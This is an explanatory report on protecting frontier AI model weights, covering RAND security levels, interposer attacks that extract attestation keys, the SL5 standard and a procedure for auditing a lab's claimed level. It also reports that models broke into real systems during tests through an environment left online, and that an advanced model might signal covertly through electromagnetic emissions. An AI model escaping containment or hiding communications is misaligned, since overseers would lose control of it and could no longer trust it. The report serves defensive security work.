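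Reviewing each operation separately may not be enough either. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warns of composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually approved operations to extract data. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. The task force suggests having the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, which needs the chip maker's help. Another option is to merge many operations into a few larger ones and verify that none of them, alone or in combination, leaks data, but this makes the lab's own software harder to write.

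### Physical attacks on protected memory

Current products fail RAND's condition on physical attack. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a device installed between a server's memory modules and their slots.

The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory, so the interposer captures only encrypted data. But current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way until the encryption key changes. If a memory location can hold only 16 possible values, an attacker who watches it long enough sees 16 encrypted patterns and can try to match each pattern to its value. Once they are matched, the attacker can tell which value the location holds from its pattern. Some of these values depend on secret keys that the processor is using, so the attacker can eventually reconstruct a key.

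| Attack | What the device does | Memory type | Affected processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Records encrypted data and matches it to known values | DDR4 | Intel's third-generation Xeon |
| Battering RAM | Makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location | DDR4 | Intel's third-generation Xeon, and AMD processors |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted data, as WireTap does | DDR5, the newer type | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD processors |

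The TEE.fail device costs less than $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts, and researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix have published its design, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation report. The team did this to make unprotected AI software appear to be running inside NVIDIA's confidential environment.

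NVIDIA's accelerators are exposed because their protection relies on the main processor. The protected virtual machine on that processor can fully configure the accelerator, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system. The SL5 Task Force lists this dependence among the gaps in Blackwell and wants accelerators that control access to their own memory regardless of what the processor does.

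Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this type. A real fix would require a new memory encryption engine inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for one unrealistic. An older Intel design defeated this type of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

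All three attacks require someone to install a device in a machine, but the machine doesn't have to be the lab's, so guarding the data center isn't enough to prevent them. An attacker could buy a server with the right processor, extract its attestation key at home and sign a false report that the server is running the lab's approved loader. If the lab's key service accepts any genuine processor, it would then send the attacker the data key. The attacker would also need the encrypted weights and a login with permission to contact the key service, so the lab's account permissions would still help protect the weights.

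The lab can block this version of the attack by accepting reports only from specific machines. This is difficult in an ordinary cloud, where the provider decides which machine a customer gets, but easy when the lab uses its own servers. An attacker would then have to put the device in one of those servers.

A guarded room keeps people away from the memory slots, and confidential computing protects against remote intruders. But the lab shouldn't count them as two of the four independent layers that SL4 requires, because confidential computing may fail once an attacker is in the room with time to install a device.

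Confidential computing is still worth having for a lab at SL3, because it would make the weights much harder to copy for a criminal group that breaks into the host software, or for a provider engineer with only remote access. The technology may also spread because keeping users' conversations private has commercial value. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a probability of about 70 percent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

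### Two ways to store weights at SL5

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. It gave two ways to store the weights at that level.

The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects labs to use for training and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights. Nobody may work on the system alone. Staff inspect every device often, perhaps weekly, for drilled holes, replaced cables and hidden electronics. If the system breaks down, they may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if the model stays offline.

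Since an isolated network can't serve customers, RAND's second option is a new kind of device, based on the HSM, that would hold a whole model instead of a key. It would run and fine-tune the model, and its hardware would make it impossible to output the weights. RAND compares this to how companies protect the root keys that secure much of the web, which are also extremely sensitive but constantly needed. The lab would train the model on the isolated network, load the weights into the devices there, and then move the devices to where customers' requests arrive.

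RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and one would be hard to build for the example lab's model. An ordinary HSM can be as small as an expansion card, but one copy of the model at 16 bits per weight needs a machine with eight B200 chips. The tamperproof enclosure would have to surround that entire server and let out its heat without leaving an opening for a probe. The lab would need 40 of these devices. RAND also left open how much flexibility to allow in fine-tuning, and whether one device may copy its weights to another when demand rises.

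RAND's specification for the enclosure also appears to contain a mistake. It calls for "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices, defines only four levels, so no vendor can meet the requirement as written. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest. It adds that even the standard it cites may not be sufficient and recommends getting advice from national security agencies.

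### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in 2026, calling it a preliminary draft. The draft drew on engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data center companies. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Jason Clinton of Anthropic, though contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large US government catalog of security controls, so it lists only what an organization must add or change. For example, one control in the catalog requires organizations to prevent data theft and test whether they have succeeded. The task force adds that hardware must limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights. A lab that already follows the catalog can therefore see what is new, but version 0.1 is far from complete because it covers only measures that take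 years to prepare.

The task force divides a lab's systems and buildings into four kinds of area.

| Area | What it contains | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Systems with no network path to protected information | May share a building with a Red Zone |
| Red Zone | All the equipment and workplaces of the SL5 Network | Sealed walls, floor and ceiling; no wireless devices; at least two fully vetted people present |
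| SL5 Network | Research systems, experiments and less sensitive models | No connection to outside networks; two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites |
| Weight Enclave | Systems inside the SL5 Network that use protected weights directly | One building per enclave; only tested and signed code; a physical cap on outgoing data; shielded racks |

The shielded racks keep the machines' electromagnetic emissions from revealing what they are computing. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The task force's second reason for the racks is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary these emissions to send messages.

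The restrictions on Weight Enclaves would prevent researchers from writing and running code interactively there, even for interpretability work. A lab could have enclaves in several buildings but couldn't connect them directly over a network, so it would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks. The task force accepts that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It also suggests ways to stay under the cap on outgoing data, such as deleting a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. If a model writes nine words of reasoning for every word of its answer, this cuts the outgoing data by 90 percent.

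The standard has no direct successor to RAND's device for serving the public. The SL5 Network contains no publicly accessible systems and is mainly intended for a lab whose AI does most of the research internally. The task force argues that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from research and less from customers. A lab that wants to sell access to an SL5 model would still need something like RAND's device.

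The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Work must start early because chip makers have to add security features before they finalize a design, and an ordinary building is hard to convert into a sealed one. On the current path, the task force expects SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force is now building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of its engineers.

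Version 0.1 makes some allowance for commercial landlords. Red and Black Zones may be in the same building, and outside technicians may enter a Red Zone if a fully vetted person escorts them throughout. This is more practical than RAND's complete ban on third parties at SL4. But the task force hasn't settled how Red Zones can safely share power, cooling and fire suppression, or whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If a lab signs a long lease before the task force decides, its building may not meet the eventual requirements.

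A lab's own security chief may certify that its building meets the standard. The task force asks whether such self-certification means much compared with government approval. It also doubts that private background checks are enough against the strongest states, since companies can't use the investigative powers that governments use to grant clearances. A cloud provider would face the same limits when vetting its staff.

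### A national sprint toward SL5

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, wants the US government to take on much of this work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo argues that companies won't close the gap alone because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind their rivals if they spend heavily on security.

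The proposed program covers hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as government teams that test AI systems by attacking them. For the buildings, government agencies would first study what an SL5 data center requires and whether they could convert an existing one. They would then run small pilot sites that can serve models but not train them. Finally, they would build full-scale data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and public-private partnerships would run them, as with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

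Government involvement makes most sense where the state has something companies can't buy, such as clearances, intelligence about attackers and tamper-resistant technology it hasn't shared so far. The case for government ownership is weaker, because the task force's draft lets a private lab build its own site, and a lab may be reluctant to put its most valuable model in a building it doesn't control. Government ownership would also make it easier for the host government to take the weights.

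Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could serve as emergency shelters for models found to be dangerous only after training. For a model that began in an ordinary cloud, this would work only if nobody had already stolen a copy. The example lab would also have to find and delete every checkpoint and research copy in its accounts, because a thief could steal any that remained.

### What the seven accounts still do

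At SL4, the weight storage account may lose its main purpose. RAND wants weights stored only in protected setups, and on a strict reading that requirement covers encrypted files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage but warn that a thief could copy them and wait for a way to decrypt them. A state can wait, so a lab aiming for SL4 should also move the encrypted files into the protected setup.

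The other accounts would support the protected setup from outside. The inference account could check customers' logins, filter their requests and pass the text to the simple devices at the boundary. The logging account would record what happens in the cloud, while the offline network would keep records of its own activity. The research account could still host work on small models that don't need this protection.

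The system that builds the loader would need more protection than before. If attackers can change the loader and get the new version approved, their version will run inside the trusted environment with access to the weights. The lab should therefore build and sign the loader in a separate account with its own administrators, and have a second team reproduce each build on other machines.

At SL5, commercial cloud accounts can't hold the weights or connect to the isolated network. They can host the company's website, ordinary business systems and less sensitive models. They could also collect outside data for training, but the task force wants that data held in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening for hidden attacks. If RAND's sealed devices ever exist, the accounts could relay customers' requests to them.

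A lab could still divide the isolated network into accounts by running cloud software on its own machines. These accounts would limit mistakes and keep researchers out of one another's projects, as they do in the commercial cloud.

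## Checking a developer's claim to a level

Suppose the example lab announces that it meets SL3, and a customer or a government agency sends a reviewer to check the claim. RAND doesn't prescribe a procedure for this, but its lists and definitions suggest one with six steps.

| Step | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| 1. List every copy of the weights and where it runs | Agreement between the lab's own list, the key service's log and a search for large files |
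| 2. Grade the weakest copy | The settings, hardware and people around that copy |
| 3. Ask which attackers and insiders the claim leaves out | A written list of exclusions, with a head count for each group of insiders |
| 4. Apply the list test and the attacker test | A note on every measure, and a written path for each serious kind of attack |
| 5. Ask for attempts to take data out | Results from a team that tried to remove a decoy file |
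| 6. Look for measures that exist only on paper | A recent record of each control refusing something |

### Finding and grading the copies

A lab's own list of places that hold its weights probably starts with the weight storage account. The reviewer should compare the list with the key service's log, which records the servers that requested decryption of a weight file. If the lab lists 40 inference machines and the past month's log shows 46, someone has to explain the other six. They may be replacements for broken machines or part of a forgotten experiment. The search for large files finds copies that never needed the master key, such as a checkpoint on a training machine's disk. The reviewer also has to ask about copies outside the lab's accounts, for example on a cloud provider's own AI service.

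A model's security level depends on its least protected copy, because a thief needs only one. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND forbids this in its SL2 list, so one such copy keeps a model at SL1, however well the lab protects the others.

The most common error at this stage is to grade only the storage account. Such a claim describes the encrypted files and the few people who may read them, but doesn't mention the servers that run the model. At the example lab, those servers hold 40 readable copies of the weights. If the servers are spread over several regions, the reviewer needs to grade the least secure region.

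### Who the claim leaves out

A lab that claims "SL3, excluding insiders" is claiming less than SL3, because RAND's OC3 class includes an insider. People can read the word "insider" very differently, as the dispute over Anthropic's definition showed, so the reviewer should ask separately about employees, contractors, the cloud provider's staff and AI agents.

A developer's level can also differ from the RAND level with a similar name. The AI company G42 has its own "Security level 2", at which even a state-sponsored group should be highly unlikely to get the weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR. RAND's SL2 is meant to stop opportunists with $10,000 to spend.

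### Measures and attack paths

For the list test, the reviewer marks each of the 106 measures up to SL3 as met, replaced by something equally good, or missing. Planned measures count as missing. Phrases like "preliminary", "rolling out" or "we expect" usually indicate a planned measure, so the reviewer should ask when each measure took effect and which copies of the weights it covers. A measure that covers only 36 of 40 inference machines also counts as missing.

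Some labs will have met only the measures that concern the cloud. About 30 of the 106 measures concern staff, testing and organization, so a lab could meet the other 76 or so, about 72 percent of the list, without a proper security team. The sign of this gap is evidence that contains only account diagrams and exported settings, with nothing about background checks or who answers an alarm at night.

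A certificate doesn't establish that a developer has reached a RAND level either. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, grades services by how much harm a breach would do, while RAND grades systems by the attacker they would stop. A certificate issued to the cloud provider can also support only the provider's part of the claim. FedRAMP approval of a cloud region, for example, doesn't cover the customer's settings, so a lab could leave its weights open to the public in an approved region.

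For the attacker test, the reviewer writes out how an attacker would get from a realistic starting point to the weights. One path might begin with a stolen login for the deployment pipeline. The attacker uses it to propose a change that lets a new role read the weights, and a second engineer has to approve the change. The reviewer then asks what would stop the attacker if that engineer approved it without looking. If nothing would, the lab has one layer on this path, and SL3 requires two.

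### Attempts to take data out

An ordinary security test may end when the testers gain an administrator's login, which doesn't show whether they could have removed a terabyte of data. In a better test, the lab fills a large file with random numbers, stores it with the same permissions and encryption key as a real model, and pays a team to get it out. The outside attack team that RAND requires at SL3 could do this. The reviewer wants to know how much data the team took out, by which route, and how long it took anyone to notice.

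One failed attempt is weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed. If a team fails *n* times and the attempts are independent, the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That rate is 95 percent after one failure and 26 percent after ten. The lab needs 14 failures to bring that rate below 20 percent, the top of RAND's lowest feasibility band. Because attempts by one team are not fully independent, the lab actually needs more than 14.

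Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks. An OC3 operation, roughly ten professionals working for five months, puts in about 217 person-weeks. A lab that claims to withstand OC3 but has survived only the smaller test has faced less than 3 percent of that effort, although AI agents can now help testers cover more ground.

One published test is roughly the kind needed. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own use of AI. According to ai.rud.is, the attacks exposed several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched. The test targeted monitoring rather than the weights, but outsiders can at least see who attacked the system, for how long and with what result.

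### Controls that exist only on paper

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. A lab that describes the environment holding its model weights as isolated should run both checks.

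Another case shows why a clean log is weak evidence. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing looked wrong.

An empty log may mean that nobody has tried anything, or that the control is off. The reviewer can find out which by asking the lab to trigger each control on purpose. Someone at the lab requests a weight file from an unapproved network, sends one megabyte more than the quota allows, and tries to approve their own change to sensitive code. Each attempt should fail and leave a record in the logging account.

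### What developers have published

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and eleven of those frameworks covered the security of weights. Frameworks can change quickly (Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026), so a reviewer should check for a newer version. The table's entries for every company except Anthropic come from METR's comparison.

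| Developer | Published position | Attackers it names | What a reviewer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do | Those of RAND's levels | Which level its models have now |
| Anthropic | Will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks | How complete its controls are |
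| OpenAI | Requires six kinds of security practice for models with "High" capability | None | What would count as failing |
| xAI | Says its standards are sufficient to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor | Non-state actors | What tests support this |

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to using RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, though it says the whole field must adopt SL4 together. The SL2 recommendations look low, because a group that wants a model's help to build a weapon may well have more than $10,000 or a contact among the developer's employees.

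These recommendations are also about future models and don't describe how Google protects its weights today. Critics complain that the companies' plans lack detail and give outsiders no way to hold a company to them. This seems fair for Google DeepMind, whose framework sets goals, with the measures behind them expected to change. The complaint applies even more to OpenAI, whose six headings, including access management and defense in depth, could describe a lab at SL2 or SL4.

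xAI makes a bolder claim, because it says that its present security would defeat a whole class of attacker. A disgruntled employee is a non-state actor too, so on a plain reading xAI claims roughly what SL3 requires. Microsoft's wording is more careful and also close to OC3. It promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats for models that it rates as high-risk.

The procedure gets furthest with Anthropic, which has published the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry, but the company says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that with this change Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, but did not lower any protection it already had. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote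 that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the insiders and state attackers it excludes from its security claims. Because of these exclusions, it claims neither SL3, which covers insiders, nor SL4.

The August report also lists ten security controls, several of which match measures on RAND's SL3 list. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. An outside reader therefore can't count any of the ten as complete.

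Two weeks later Anthropic described the results of a security drive that began in April. It had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now blocked outgoing traffic by default. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These changes point toward SL3, but RAND's ceilings are numerical and Anthropic gave no figures to compare with them. Blocking traffic by default also doesn't establish how much data can leave through the permitted exceptions.

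### Why developers say so little

Developers withhold detail mainly because it would help attackers. Anthropic reserves the right to redact information that someone could exploit to cause harm, trade secrets, and legally protected information, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar division in law, with developers describing their security publicly at a high level and giving the details to a government agency on request.

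The argument is sound for some facts and weak for others. A thief would benefit from knowing which six controls have caveats. A thief would probably gain much less from learning the date and budget of the last attempt to take data out, or whether a claim covers every copy of the weights, so a developer could publish those facts and still keep its weaknesses private.

Without such facts, outsiders have to rely on estimates. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some labs were much lower. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and noted that no lab states its level publicly.

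The estimate deserves some weight because the task force works with people across the industry. But it names no labs, is 18 months old, and seems inconsistent with the remark about laptops in the same talk. Thiergart may have been describing which measures the labs were working on, in which case a lab could be "starting SL4" while it still has a copy of its weights that doesn't meet SL2.

### Security as a reason to delay training

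In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave weight security as a reason for delaying a model. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve both, and no incident prompted the decision, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

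A reviewer can use the admission that Anthropic's security in the fall of 2026 fell short of its own standard for the next model. However, the passage doesn't specify a RAND level or a test that the company must pass before training starts. A delay shows that a company is willing to give up time for security, but anything it builds in those six weeks counts only as a planned measure until someone checks it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that Anthropic was giving up any time, and asked whether it had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway, which public information doesn't settle.

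### Who could check from outside

Anthropic's policy provides for some outside review, though not much of it concerns security. Anthropic promises an external review of a risk report if the report covers models that can automate AI research and redactions have removed important information. It also promises a public or private review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. The reviewers must have experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from breaking into a cloud organization. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether they worked.

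In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require audits and embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators. An evaluator could watch the lab trigger its security controls, which a reader of a public report cannot do. Each evaluator would also add to the lab's number of insiders.

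RAND has studied what a full system of verification might look like. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement, and that security suffers when any of these is weak. It then sketched three regimes for AI.

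- Congress could give a new institute in the Commerce Department the power to set standards for high-risk developers. It would inspect sites in person, protect whistleblowers and send government teams to attack the developers' systems. It could also suspend a developer's operations.
- The government could extend FedRAMP to AI developers and buy only from those that pass. An outside assessor would audit them periodically, and they would run regular vulnerability scans.
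- The industry could certify itself through a consortium, with similar scans and audits and a public register of certified companies.

Scans and periodic audits mostly help with the list test. Government attack teams come much closer to the attacker test, particularly at SL4, where the attacker is a state and few private testers have a state's tools. Mitch and colleagues likewise rate the government-enforced regime highest for security and the only one likely to defend against states, but also the most burdensome for industry. A lab that claims only SL2 or SL3 probably doesn't need that regime, because a good private team with a decoy file and several months would tell a customer most of what matters.

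### Grading the example lab

The last table shows the results of applying the procedure to three designs for the example lab. The grades are judgments made on the assumption that the lab meets RAND's staff, testing and office measures for SL2, every copy of the weights gets the same protection, and the security team still has four people.

| Design | List test | Attacker test | Level it can claim |
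|---|---|---|---|
| Seven accounts, with the provider's default encryption | Misses the SL2 measure on keys | Stops many OC2 attackers, until someone misconfigures the weight store | SL1 |
| The same, with separate keys, expiring access, reviewed interfaces and output-rate limits | Meets SL2; misses SL3 on the network, shared machines, independent layers and security staff | Stops most OC2 attackers and some OC3 attackers | SL2 |
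| The same, on dedicated machines in a government region | Meets SL2; misses SL3 on independent layers and security staff | Probably stops many OC3 outsiders, but insiders only if the output-rate limits hold up in testing | SL2 |

Moving to a government region doesn't raise the lab's security level. To claim SL3, the lab would also have to hire 20 more security staff, meet SL3's requirements for screening and outside testing, and add a security layer that doesn't depend on the provider's permission system.

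The shortage of staff matters in practice because a team of four could not keep even one person watching for alarms at all times. Working 40 hours each, they would cover only 160 of the 168 hours in a week. A thief with a fast connection needs about 13 minutes to copy the weights, and could do it while nobody was watching.
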